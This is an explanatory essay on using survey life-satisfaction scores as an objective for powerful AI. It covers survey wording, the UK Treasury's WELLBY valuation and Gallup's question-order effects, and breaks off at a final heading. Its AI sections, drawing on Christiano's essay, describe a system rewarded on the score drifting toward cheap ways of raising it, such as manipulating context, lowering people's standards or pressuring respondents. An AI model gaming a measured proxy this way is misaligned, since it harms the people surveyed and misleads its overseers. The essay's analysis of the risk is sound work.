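# Reported life satisfaction as an objective for powerful AI systems

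## What a life-satisfaction score measures and how it could become a target

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Surveys ask people to rate this, usually from 0 to 10, and economists, psychologists and governments use the averages to compare countries, follow a population over time and weigh one policy against another. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD member countries, most of them wealthy, collected life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The British Treasury lets officials count it when they appraise public spending. Much of the score's appeal is that answering takes seconds and people judge their own lives. These features also make it an easy objective to give a powerful AI system, but whether that would be wise depends on what can raise the score besides a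 better life.

### The questions

The wording of the standard question is nearly fixed. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that national statistics offices have interviewers first explain that 0 means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied", and then ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The phrase "these days" is deliberately vague. The OECD tells interviewers that it wants respondents' considered judgement, not their mood at that moment.

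The polling company Gallup uses another item, the Cantril ladder, named after the social researcher Hadley Cantril. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the "best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst, and name the step on which they feel they stand "at this time". The question does not include the word "satisfied". Gallup asked it in 142 countries in 2022, according to *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a review of how economists use such data.

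Psychologists often prefer several items to one. Ed Diener and three co-authors published one such scale in the 1985 paper *The Satisfaction with Life Scale*. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), giving a total between 5 and 35. The first statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The second says that the conditions of one's life are excellent, and the third is "I am satisfied with life". The fourth says that one has got the important things one wants, and the fifth is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". None of the five mentions health, money or family, because Diener left respondents to weigh such things as they choose.

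All three instruments measure life evaluation, one of the three kinds of subjective wellbeing that the OECD distinguishes. The second kind is affect, meaning a person's feelings at a particular time, which statisticians usually measure by asking how happy, worried, calm or sad the person felt yesterday. The third is eudaimonia, a Greek term for living well, which covers a sense that what one does is meaningful and worthwhile. A person can rate high on one kind and low on another. For example, someone in chronic pain may judge her life a success because of what she contributes to others. Across individuals, the correlation between life satisfaction and positive feelings is only about 0.40, a figure that Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues quote from the 2009 report by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi on measuring social progress.

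### From a life to a number

To answer any of these questions a person has to take in the question and decide what it covers, recall parts of their life, compare what comes to mind with some standard, and pick a number. Things can go differently at each step. A simple formula keeps the possibilities apart:

report = a + b × q + c + d

Here q is the person's judgement of their life against their standard, expressed on a common scale. The terms a and b describe how the person uses the scale. a shifts all of their answers up or down, and b stretches or squeezes the differences between them. The term c is the effect of temporary context, such as the preceding question or a good mood. The last term, d, is deliberate misstatement, the difference between the number a person gives and the number they would give if their answer had no consequences.

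Suppose two people both judge their lives at q = 7. One takes the scale at face value (a = 0, b = 1) and answers 7. The other avoids the ends of scales (a = 2, b = 0.6), so her score is 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 and she answers 6. If a cheerful mood adds half a point and a wish to please the interviewer adds one more, the total is 7.7 and she answers 8, though neither her life nor her judgement of it has changed. Her b also matters for policy, because a reform that raised her judgement by one point would raise her report by only 0.6 before rounding.

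The straight-line form is a defensible simplification. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues cite their own work in which linear functions were a good approximation of the translation from each respondent's scale to a common one. Other economists doubt that the steps on such a scale are equal, and differences in scale use need separate evidence. The formula also ignores the ends of the scale, where someone who already answers 10 cannot report an improvement.

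Much of the philosophical difficulty lies in q, because a judgement against a standard changes when the standard changes. Griffes (2019), in the online forum post *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction*, asked what a ten means: the most satisfying life one can imagine, the most satisfying life objectively, or the best that one's own life could plausibly become, given how it has gone so far. He thought people mean something like the last, which would leave out lives very unlike their own. A reader replied with a passage from the *Oxford Handbook of Happiness* about two invented women. Rosa gets nearly everything she wants but is dissatisfied because she will settle for nothing less than all of it, while Juliet gets very little of what she wants and is content. Juliet has the higher q, but it would be odd to conclude that she has the better life, even if the only test is how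 far each woman has achieved her own aims. The passage concedes that such differences may often cancel out in large populations, provided the groups being compared do not have systematically different standards.

The formula has no term for wellbeing itself, so even a perfectly honest and calibrated report of q would not settle how well a life is going. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues treat wellbeing as the quality of a person's life according to some philosophical view of what makes life good, and the survey answer as, at best, information about it. On a hedonist view, wellbeing is happiness net of pain. Most economists take it to be the satisfaction of a person's preferences, and others, following Sen and Martha Nussbaum, look at what people are free to do and be, whatever they prefer. An answer of 8 is stronger evidence of wellbeing on some of these views than on others.

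### What respondents have in mind

In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people what went into their answers to happiness questions, which economists who analyse such data have mostly assumed. In June 2014 they recruited 3,040 American adults online, in a sample that resembled the population but was not representative of it. They gave each person one of eight questions at random. Three were the standard life-satisfaction, ladder and happiness questions, and the other five were new. Respondents then moved sliders, coded from 0 to 100, to show how much weight they had given various considerations in their answer.

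People answered quickly, in a median of 12.6 seconds, and most of the variation between questions came from reading time. Benjamin and colleagues were unsure whether respondents had relied on a shortcut, such as how they felt at that moment, or already had a rough answer ready. Wording affected the answers considerably. Respondents were randomly assigned to questions, yet the median answer was 8 for life satisfaction and 6 for the ladder.

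Income and financial security, family life, physical health, mental health and security about the future carried the most weight, in much the same order whichever question people had answered. On average, respondents gave every time period, from "right this moment" to their entire life including the future, a weight above the midpoint of the slider. With the three standard questions, however, they gave the present moment and the present day more weight than a lifetime. Benjamin and colleagues considered it implausible that anyone's real priorities put the next few minutes above the rest of their life. The results fit neither of two ways an economist might read the score. If it measured how life is going at present, the past and future should get no weight, and if it were a verdict on a whole life, the whole life should dominate.

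At least three quarters of those who answered each question also gave some weight to a wider group, and in the follow-up their immediate family came second only to themselves. Small changes in wording had the expected effect. Self and family received 80 and 60 when the question was about "personal" wellbeing, and 73 and 72 when it was about the wellbeing of "you and your family". If the same holds for q in general, one way to raise a mother's score is to improve her child's life, and any difference between the scores of parents and childless people would partly reflect whom they were thinking of.

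The survey also gives preliminary results on the standard inside q. For the three usual questions, respondents gave the most weight to their usual emotions and feelings. Comparisons with their own goals and their own past came close behind, and comparison with an absolute standard generally came last. This fits poorly with the official aim of collecting a judgement and leaving feelings to other items. One group of psychologists, whom the same reader quoted to Griffes, argues that answers to such a general question reflect a deep and stable positive mood, not an evaluation. The slider data don't support that stronger claim, since goals and past counted for nearly as much as feelings. But they suggest that anything that changes how people usually feel will also change how they rate their lives.

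People who are asked why they gave an answer may make up a respectable reason. Benjamin and colleagues reply in part by comparing their slider weights with an earlier study in which people made hypothetical choices between parts of life. For the twelve parts they could match, the slider weights and the values implied by those choices correlated at 0.77. Benjamin and colleagues also argue that anyone who uses happiness data already relies on people's ability to look inward and report what they find. This is a fair reply to economists who trust the score and distrust the sliders, but it doesn't address influences that respondents cannot notice, which may make up most of c.

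### The score as a target

Statisticians designed life-satisfaction questions to observe people, but AI researchers worry about what happens when someone tries to raise the answers. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a gradual and a sudden way advanced AI might go wrong. He illustrates the gradual one with pairs of goals, one easy to measure and the other not. One pair contrasts improving a person's reported life satisfaction with "actually helping me live a good life".

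He explains the difference with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead to the vote. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows whether an attempt succeeded. The helper has to understand why a given step would leave Bob better off.

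Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it makes the first kind of task much easier. A system can try a huge number of strategies and actions if it gets a measurable result soon enough to learn from, and a life-satisfaction answer takes about thirteen seconds. The system receives only the left-hand side of the formula. It gets the same credit for a point whether it came from better housing, a lower standard, a well-timed question or a frightened respondent, and it will drift towards whichever of these is easiest to produce.

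This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people try to improve the measure itself. Reported and actual crime, another of Christiano's pairs, are a familiar example. While nobody is rewarded for lowering the reported figure, it gives a rough idea of how much crime there is. Once a police chief's career depends on it, officers can lower it by preventing burglaries or, with less work, by discouraging victims from filing reports. The figure is a usable proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, only as long as no one has a reason to discourage reports.

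Christiano expects that for a while people will notice when a proxy fails, improve it, and add ad hoc rules against manipulation. He fears that this repair work will eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people will hand it over to systems that also pursue something measurable. The essay makes an argument and a forecast but reports no experiment, and it mentions life satisfaction in only one line. A defender of the score can accept the Bob example and still deny the conclusion by arguing that survey designers have spent decades finding and correcting distortions, and that a capable system could help them do it faster. The disagreement is then about whether distortions can be found and corrected faster than they are exploited. Existing safeguards, such as putting the life-satisfaction question near the start of the interview, were responses to accidents of survey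 design, and nobody designed them to withstand a search for the distortions they miss.

How bad the result would be depends on which terms can change, by how much, and how easily. Each case below changes one part of the formula. The order of questions in a poll changes c, and respondents' habits in using numbers change a and b. A warning from an official before the interviewer arrives changes d. Changes in q are harder to judge, because q can rise when a person's life improves, but also when they lower their standards, remember selectively or have their brain stimulated by an electrode.

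## The British Treasury's case for counting life satisfaction

The British government already assigns a monetary value to a point of life satisfaction. The rules are in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the Green Book, the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Defending the score is demanding in this setting because analysts have to weigh it in pounds against roads, hospitals and flood walls.

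### What a point is worth

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. HM Treasury recommends valuing it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, and using £10,000 and £16,000 to test how much a conclusion depends on that value. The value is the same for rich and poor, for gains and losses, and for people who start at 3 or at 8.

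Suppose a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for two years. It produces 0.3 × 1,000 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs, worth £7.8 million at £13,000 each, so it appears to justify a cost of £6 million. Now suppose that 0.1 of the 0.3 points appears only because participants feel grateful to the staff who hand out the questionnaire and answer a little higher. Then 200 of the WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million, are not real. The true benefit is £5.2 million, which is less than the cost, so a bias too small to notice in one person's answers has reversed the advice.

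Small errors also add up across large populations. The method treats a loss of 0.7 points for one person as equal to a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people, so a shift of 0.1 points across a city of a million counts as £1.3 billion a year.

The Treasury guards against such errors by being strict about evidence. It advises analysts to have most confidence in randomised trials, which compare people who received a programme with similar people who did not, and in natural experiments such as lottery wins. They should have almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions with noisy measures. A control group removes much of c, the context term in the formula above, because a sunny week or a badly placed question raises both groups' answers and drops out of the difference between them. But it can't remove any effect the programme itself has on the answers, such as the gratitude in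 the example. The Treasury also concedes that few such trials have measured wellbeing.

The method is most useful for effects that ordinary prices don't capture. In British data, moving from employment to unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.53), on top of the effect of the lost wages. The drop lasts as long as the person is out of work. At £13,000 a point, it is valued at £5,980 a year. An analyst who counted only wages would undervalue any scheme that keeps people in jobs.

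### How the Treasury arrived at £13,000

Life satisfaction has no market price, so its monetary value has to be estimated in other ways. Sara MacLennan and Iven Stead, two government economists, compared ways of doing this in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021). The £13,000 figure is the rounded midpoint of their two preferred estimates.

The lower estimate is based on the value British officials give to a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year lived in full health. That value is £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 after adjusting for inflation and economic growth. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and MacLennan and Stead assumed that a life as bad as death would rate a 1. A QALY is therefore equivalent to seven points of life satisfaction for one year, so one point for one year is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

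The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that people are indifferent between living and dying at a life satisfaction of 1. A small British study put that level at about 2, which would make a point worth roughly £11,700. MacLennan and Stead chose the lower figure because many more people answer 2 or below than take their own lives. That inference is loose, since people can have reasons to go on living other than satisfaction with their lives.

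The higher estimate comes from the economist Daniel Fujiwara, who asked 282 people in Britain to choose between two options ten times each, to estimate what they would pay for a change in life satisfaction. His model assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra pound matters less the higher a person's income. The effect of log income was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, which the Treasury converted to 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio between the numbers of possible answers. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649 for one point. Matching the ends of the two scales would instead mean multiplying by 10/6, which would value a point at about £14,700.

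MacLennan and Stead rejected a method that would have changed the result far more. In studies of lottery winners, extra money has a small long-run effect on satisfaction, so it takes a lot of money to make up for a lost point. With an income effect of 0.35 instead of 1.96, a point for one year is valued at around £80,000, more than the government's value for an entire year of healthy life. MacLennan and Stead described estimates of this size as the most robust for the long-run effect of income. They rejected the estimates because the resulting values would conflict with others already in use, and because cost-benefit analysis aims to measure what people would pay now rather than how money eventually affects them.

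The Treasury chose the £13,000 price largely for consistency. This is reasonable in a system that has to add up many kinds of benefit, and the price makes no difference when analysts compare programmes that all aim at wellbeing. It matters when a mental-health service competes with a road for funding. The answer then depends on a figure that could have been six times higher and that rests on what people say they would pay, the kind of evidence that life-satisfaction data were meant to improve on.

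### Why trust people's own verdicts

Economists usually value things without a market price by asking people what they would pay, or by inferring it from what they buy. Both methods assume that people know in advance what will make their lives better, and HM Treasury cites research showing that they often don't. In wellbeing valuation, analysts instead compare the life satisfaction of people who have experienced something with that of similar people who have not, so nobody has to predict its effect. The questionnaire need not mention what the analysts are valuing, so a respondent who hates aircraft noise, for example, has no obvious way to exaggerate the value of quiet.

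The two approaches can give very different values. Estimates for Anglian Water's customers put sewage flooding inside the home at £145,220 per property using the WELLBY and £101,500 using a survey of willingness to pay. For sewage flooding outside the home, the estimates were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury explains the difference by noting that the first method used floods customers had experienced, while the second asked them about reducing a hypothetical risk.

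Several of the scholars behind the method also make a broader argument, that it lets people decide for themselves what a good life is. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Andrew Clark, Richard Layard and three co-authors call life satisfaction a democratic measure because respondents judge their lives by whatever they think important. No researcher has to decide how much a marriage counts against a pay rise. John Helliwell, a founding editor of the annual World Happiness Report, defends its country rankings similarly. An index that combines income, schooling and life expectancy needs weights chosen by experts, whereas people evaluating their own lives supply the weights themselves.

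Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel, whose work the Treasury adapted for its QALY calculation, wrote *A happy choice* (2020) with Clark and Layard. The paper argues that wellbeing should be the goal of government and stresses that citizens are political agents whose own evaluations deserve respect. Layard had given a different reason in *Happiness* (2005), where he argued that happiness is the ultimate goal because it needs no further justification, whereas we can always ask why health or income is good.

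These reasons lead to different conclusions about what may be done to raise the score. If feeling good is what matters, reported life satisfaction is an imperfect stand-in, since the two correlate only modestly. If respect for people's own judgement is what matters, that judgement has authority because it is theirs, and a government that raised the score by secretly influencing it would be overriding what it claimed to respect. This second, democratic argument is the better defence of the score, but it limits how anyone may raise it, and the score doesn't record whether they kept to that limit.

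The comparison with democracy is also limited. Voters know what an election decides and can hear arguments beforehand, while survey respondents give a number in a few seconds without knowing that it may help put a price on aircraft noise. Adding the answers assumes that one person's point equals another's, which later calibration studies examine. The philosopher Michael Plant has also questioned whether a person's judgment of their life is what makes it go well.

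### Whether the numbers predict behaviour

Many economists distrust these data simply because an 8 out of 10 is a made-up number on a scale without units. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald accept that description in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) and ask whether the numbers are informative anyway. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of randomly sampled people in Germany, Britain and Australia over four decades, with about 700,000 observations in all. They compared people's ratings of their feelings with what the same people did later, such as leaving a neighbourhood, a partner or a job, or going to hospital.

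People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do these things, and a single rating predicted behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The pattern held across countries and kinds of action, and it was fairly close to a straight line. This helps the Treasury's case because a fixed price per point assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8. That assumption looks less arbitrary if both steps change behaviour by about the same amount.

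People's ratings of a job or home are naturally more closely linked to whether they leave it than their ratings of life as a whole are. A Finnish study by Heli Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues (2001) used a measure closer to overall life satisfaction. The researchers gave about 29,000 adults a four-question life-satisfaction questionnaire in 1975 and followed them for twenty years. Those who were dissatisfied at the start were about three times as likely to die by suicide, after adjusting for age. However, one of the questions was about loneliness, so the scale was not the same as the single official question.

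Satisfaction seems to matter at elections too. Peter Lamb, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that wellbeing predicts European election results better than traditional economic measures do (Hansard, 2026). George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020) had reported evidence for this by comparing national surveys with election results since the 1970s.

In nearly all of these surveys, nobody had much to gain from the answers. The studies therefore give good reason to think that ordinary differences in reported scores reflect something people act on, but they can't establish that an engineered rise would mean the same thing. They do suggest a way to check what a rise means. If a programme has really improved a neighbourhood, residents should report more satisfaction and fewer should move away. If scores rise but people keep leaving at the same rate, something other than the neighbourhood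 has probably changed. The check would stop being useful once officials tried to satisfy it too, for instance by making it harder to move.

### When a government wants a higher number

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who did some of the best-known early economic research on happiness, oppose maximising it. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) and *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (2012) argue that the proposal assumes a planner who wants only what is good for citizens, while real politicians also want to stay in office. Once national happiness becomes the measure of a government's success, ministers, civil servants and interest groups have a reason to manipulate the indicator. Frey and Stutzer point out that governments have already done this with figures such as unemployment, where changing the definition of who counts is easier than finding people work. Respondents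 may also answer strategically, to reward or punish those in power. The incentive to manipulate the indicator is even stronger if Ward is right that happier electorates favour the parties in office.

A happiness survey near Nanjing received scripted answers, but manipulation can be subtler. A government can reword the question, move it to a different place in the interview or redefine the population. The large British survey behind the official figures leaves out people in care homes and prisons. This need not be manipulation, but such technical decisions can move an average without improving anyone's life.

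Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to inform public debate and compare institutions, but leave the choice of policy to the political process. Defenders of the British method can reply that it already works much like this. The Treasury's current manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, is for assessing options, while ministers set the objectives. Analysts may not base a recommendation on a single summary figure. The Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the department seeking funding, collects the main wellbeing data. Many of the estimates come from surveys answered years before anyone proposed the policy, so officials who favour it can't change the answers.

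This is a strong reply, but the line between appraising and targeting is less firm than it sounds. HM Treasury allows wellbeing to be a direct objective of a policy, and encourages departments to measure it again afterwards to see whether the policy worked. The people who run a programme may then collect the survey answers used to decide whether it continues. Bidders for funding also have a motive to overstate the benefits before a programme starts. Public Finance's *The value of wellbeing? £13,000, says Treasury* (2021) reported that public bodies could now put a monetary value on wellbeing when they bid for central funds, and a bidder who can't influence the respondents can still pick the most flattering study. Some defenders want to go well beyond the present rules. HM Treasury's discussion paper cites Clark and his colleagues among those who would replace money with wellbeing as the common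 unit of policy analysis.

Picking the option with the highest estimated benefit tends to overstate that benefit, and the error grows with the number of options compared. If every option would truly raise satisfaction by 0.2 points, and estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of five estimates will be about 0.32 on average. The highest of 1,000 will typically be about 0.52, so more than half of the apparent benefit is error, even though nobody has lied or pressured a respondent and the statistics office has made no mistakes. A new trial of the chosen option would reveal the overestimate. British departments usually compare a short list, so the problem is modest for them. It would be serious for an AI system that could generate thousands of options and had permission to act on the one with the highest estimate.

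### Official use in 2026

The Treasury has kept the WELLBY but has not replaced the guidance that sets its monetary value. The February 2026 edition of its Green Book defines the unit and refers readers to the wellbeing supplement for the value. Analysts therefore still start from £13,000 in 2019 prices and adjust it for inflation and growth in real income per head. They raise the income growth factor to the power of 1.3, so a 10% rise in real income per head increases the value of a WELLBY by about 13% before inflation. MacLennan and Stead expected to revisit the value whenever the government revised its price for a QALY.

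Ministers support the method without giving it much prominence. In *Fiscal Policy*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister James Murray said that the Treasury "does use wellbeing metrics in policy development" (Murray, 2025). When Lamb asked in June 2026 whether the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, planned to update the wellbeing guidance, she referred him to the 2021 text and the new Green Book. She then talked mainly about investment outside London and promised that a minister would meet him, according to Hansard. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which had reviewed evidence for British policymakers since 2014, closed in April 2024. On its website, Hey (2021), in *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book*, had welcomed the guidance as the product of twenty years of work. The website is now an archive.

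Scotland follows the Green Book too, and a Scottish Government evaluation uses the WELLBY to value the move from unemployment into work. Its National Performance Framework takes a broader view of wellbeing, with eleven outcomes that include health, poverty, culture and human rights. Canada's 2021 Quality of Life Framework gives a central place to life satisfaction and a sense of meaning and purpose, but also includes dozens of other indicators. New Zealand passed a law in 2020 that required its Treasury to report regularly on wellbeing, and the Treasury's first report also covered much more than satisfaction. Collections of indicators like these make it harder to choose between two policies, because nobody has decided how much weight each indicator should get. But a government that raised reported satisfaction while health or housing got worse would have to publish both facts.

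## Question order, mood and wording: the Gallup poll of 2008 and 2009

A telephone poll that Gallup began on 2 January 2008 provides some of the best evidence of how large a context effect, the term c in the formula above, can be. Interviewers called about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day and asked them, among many other things, to place themselves on the Cantril ladder. The Princeton economist Angus Deaton used about a million answers from the first three years to study how Americans fared during the financial crisis.

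Deaton reported in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) that the largest single change in ladder scores in those years was a sudden rise on 6 April 2009. It happened because Gallup had added a question to its interview. Unemployment was still climbing, and share prices were far below their level before the crash. Given the usual link between income and ladder scores, income per head would have had to more than double to produce such a rise. The main news that day was an earthquake in Italy, an American defence budget and a country music award, none of which is a likely cause.

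### The political questions

Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup used the same calls to ask about politics, and it put those questions first, as it usually did. That order kept the rest of the interview from influencing the political answers, but it also meant that everyone reached the ladder question straight after talking about politics. The political questions were bland. *Adjustments to Gallup-Healthways Life Evaluation Scores* (2011), Gallup's own account, gives as examples which party people identified with, whom they would vote for and how likely they were to vote. For some months interviewers also asked whether people approved of the president.

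The two accounts differ slightly on how the problem was discovered. According to Deaton, the ladder average moved when Gallup changed its political questions to suit the election calendar, which prompted Gallup to run an experiment. According to Gallup, it cut back the political questions after the election and asked them of only half the sample, and its analysts then noticed that this half gave gloomier answers. Either way, from 6 January 2009 Gallup randomly assigned people either to hear the political questions or to go straight to the ladder. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any lasting gap had to come from the questions.

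The gap was about 0.6 of a rung and lasted until 5 April. Gallup did roughly 90,000 interviews over those 90 days, so sampling error can't explain it. On inauguration day, 20 January, Gallup asked neither group about politics, and the gap shrank to 0.15, about what chance alone would produce with 500 people in each group.

### How much 0.6 of a rung is

Deaton compared the gap of 0.6 rungs with the things economists expect to matter. In the same poll, unemployed people stood 0.82 rungs below full-time employees with similar incomes and characteristics. About three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the national average as much as the political questions did. Ladder scores rose by 0.41 rungs for each unit of the natural logarithm of income, so a drop of 0.6 rungs corresponds to 0.6 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 1.46 units, or a fall in income of more than three quarters.

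| Change | Effect on the average ladder score |
|---|---|
| Political questions just before the ladder | −0.6 |
| The same, with a question about personal life in between | less than −0.1 |
| One person becoming unemployed (that person's own score) | −0.82 |
| Recession, predicted from income and unemployment | −0.06 |
| Recession, January 2008 to December 2010, after correction | −0.08 |

Deaton predicted the recession's effect from the largest changes consistent with the data, a 5% fall in income and a rise of five percentage points in unemployment. These give 0.05 × 0.41 + 0.05 × 0.82 ≈ 0.06. The actual fall between the start and end of the period was close to that, although the average dropped further in the months around the stock market's low point. Over the whole period, the recession changed the average by about a tenth as much as a few polling questions did. A single day's poll of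 1,000 interviews could not detect an effect of 0.06, which is slightly smaller than the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

The error also made ladder scores appear to have more than recovered by the spring of 2009, when the corrected scores had still not returned to their January 2008 level by the end of 2010. Deaton corrected the scores using two later questions about standard of living, whose answers predict the ladder well. He estimated this relationship among people who were asked no political questions and applied it to the 2008 interviews. But the political questions had affected the later answers too. People who were asked them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though about sixteen other questions, mostly on health, came in between. Deaton therefore added a second, smaller correction.

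Gallup made a similar correction, which raised its 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. The 0.3 increase is only half the gap that the random split revealed in 2009, so either the political questions lowered scores less in 2008 or the correction was incomplete. Gallup tested its method on people who had not been asked the political questions, and the estimates came close to their actual answers, particularly in monthly averages. This supports the defenders' view that analysts can find and correct distortions, but the correction depended on an experiment that Gallup ran only after a full year of affected interviews.

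### Who lowered their answers

Gallup's explanation was that politics puts people in a negative frame of mind, and Deaton thought that Americans disliked politics so much that a reminder of it lowered their view of their own lives. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016), a later analysis of the random split, shows that this was too simple. Being asked whether they were satisfied with the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they were dissatisfied with it. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. The political questions also raised older people's ratings relative to younger people's.

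So the effect depended on the answer people had just given as well as on the question. Someone who says that the country is heading the wrong way seems to carry some of that verdict over to their own life, and a supporter of a new president may carry over a favorable one. A general bad mood explains the evidence less well. Hearing the political questions made no detectable difference to whether people reported smiling, enjoyment or happiness, and it raised reports of stress by only 1.7 percentage points and of worry and anger by 0.6 points each. The questions about emotions covered the previous day, though, so they are a weak test of how people felt during the call.

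Given this finding, Gallup could not have solved the problem by keeping the political questions in place permanently, because the ladder would then have partly measured approval of the country's direction. If the questions lowered everyone's answer by 0.6, comparisons between years would still be sound. But suppose that hearing them lowers the score of each person who disapproves of the country's direction by one point and does not affect anyone else's. With 60% disapproving, the average falls by 0.6. If an election then brings disapproval down to 40%, the average rises by 0.2 although nobody's life has changed.

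From 6 April 2009, to refocus respondents' attention, Gallup's interviewers asked "are you satisfied with your personal life today?" after the political questions. The gap fell from 0.6 to less than 0.1 of a rung, which produced the jump in the national average. In August Gallup also dropped the question about the direction of the country and kept only the one about presidential approval, after which the two groups' averages were indistinguishable.

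The World Happiness Report (2013) credits such a transition question with removing over 80% of the political effect, but warns that it may lead people to think mainly of family and relationships when they judge their lives. Deaton and Stone are less optimistic than Gallup. They describe the effects as large and hard to remove, and stress that these effects change how groups rank. Even when the average looks right, a comparison between young and old people, or black and white people, can still be wrong.

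### Weather, mood and dating

Psychologists had warned about such effects for decades, based on much smaller samples. For *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Those reached on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives, but the difference largely disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their present mood as a shortcut to judging their lives, and discount it once they notice that something irrelevant has caused it.

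In a second famous experiment, described in *Priming and communication* (1988), Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the answers was about zero when the general question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. A correlation of 0.66 would mean that dating accounted for more than 40% of the differences in happiness. Strack and Schwarz later argued that people have no stable inner state of wellbeing to report, and instead form a judgement when asked.

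The two experiments have different implications for manipulation. If weather or mood changes answers, it can move a whole population's average. The dating result is about a correlation, which can change while the average stays the same. Thinking about dating might raise the answers of students who date often and lower those of students who don't. This would still damage research, because a study of what makes people happy could wrongly conclude that whatever it asked about first was important.

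Neither result has held up well in larger tests:

- Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi (2005), in *The influence of chronically and temporarily accessible information on life satisfaction judgments*, pooled earlier experiments on question order and ran new ones. On average, the order had little effect on how closely satisfaction with one part of life matched satisfaction with the whole.
- Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013), in *Does life seem better on a sunny day?*, compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans in all 50 states over five years. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few effects they found were tiny.
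- Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being*, repeated or adapted the mood experiments in nine studies with between 118 and 401 participants each. Most found no significant effect, and the rest found much smaller ones than the originals.

The original weather study's small size helps explain the discrepancy. Its 84 participants were divided into six groups of about 14. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, as in the Gallup poll, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.76. A difference would have to be about 1.5 points or more to be statistically significant, so an experiment this small can detect an effect only if the effect is very large or chance has exaggerated it.

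Gallup's data also suggest that passing mood doesn't strongly affect how people judge their lives. Americans reported clearly better feelings at weekends than on weekdays, but their average ladder score hardly varied over the week. Deaton suspects that the ladder is less affected by mood than the usual life-satisfaction question, because the word "satisfied" may invite people to report how they feel at the moment.

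Critics also point out that people often give different answers when an interviewer asks the same question twice. One claim is that the correlation between the two answers is usually around 0.40 and never above 0.60, even within a one-hour interview. On the blog Replication Index, Schimmack replies that single questions about almost anything personal are this noisy, with typical reliabilities of about 0.6, give or take 0.2. This is a good defence of averages, since random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of people, but it doesn't address the bias from a preamble that pushes many people's answers in the same direction.

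Other large surveys show that opening with political questions need not distort reported life satisfaction much. Until 2002 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, usually asked about life satisfaction after various opinion questions. From then on, it almost always asked about life satisfaction before any other subjective question. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a study of forty years of Dutch data, reports no noticeable change after the switch. The study compared different years instead of randomly assigning the question order, and the Eurobarometer offers only four possible answers, which makes a modest shift harder to detect. The finding is still a reason not to apply Gallup's 0.6 to every survey.

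Schimmack and Oishi's work suggests one reason why a few questions about politics had an effect that sunshine, mood and dating mostly did not. Most people already have their family, health and money in mind when they judge their lives, so an earlier question about these adds little. Few would spontaneously consider the state of the nation, so a question about it introduces something new. This would also explain how a large context effect can coexist with a stable judgement, since most of what determines an answer can be stable while one part remains easy to change. The chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues similarly that the influence of a preceding question doesn't rule out more lasting sources of information.

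Questions about people's own lives can also move the average, but in the opposite direction from Gallup's political questions. In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, an experiment with university students, those who rated separate areas of their lives before giving an overall rating gave higher overall ratings on average. Their answers also varied less and were more reliable and valid. It is hard to say which order is neutral, because a statistician could defend asking about the separate areas first on the grounds that it makes people think more carefully, and an official could recommend it to get a higher number.

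### What the ladder makes people think about

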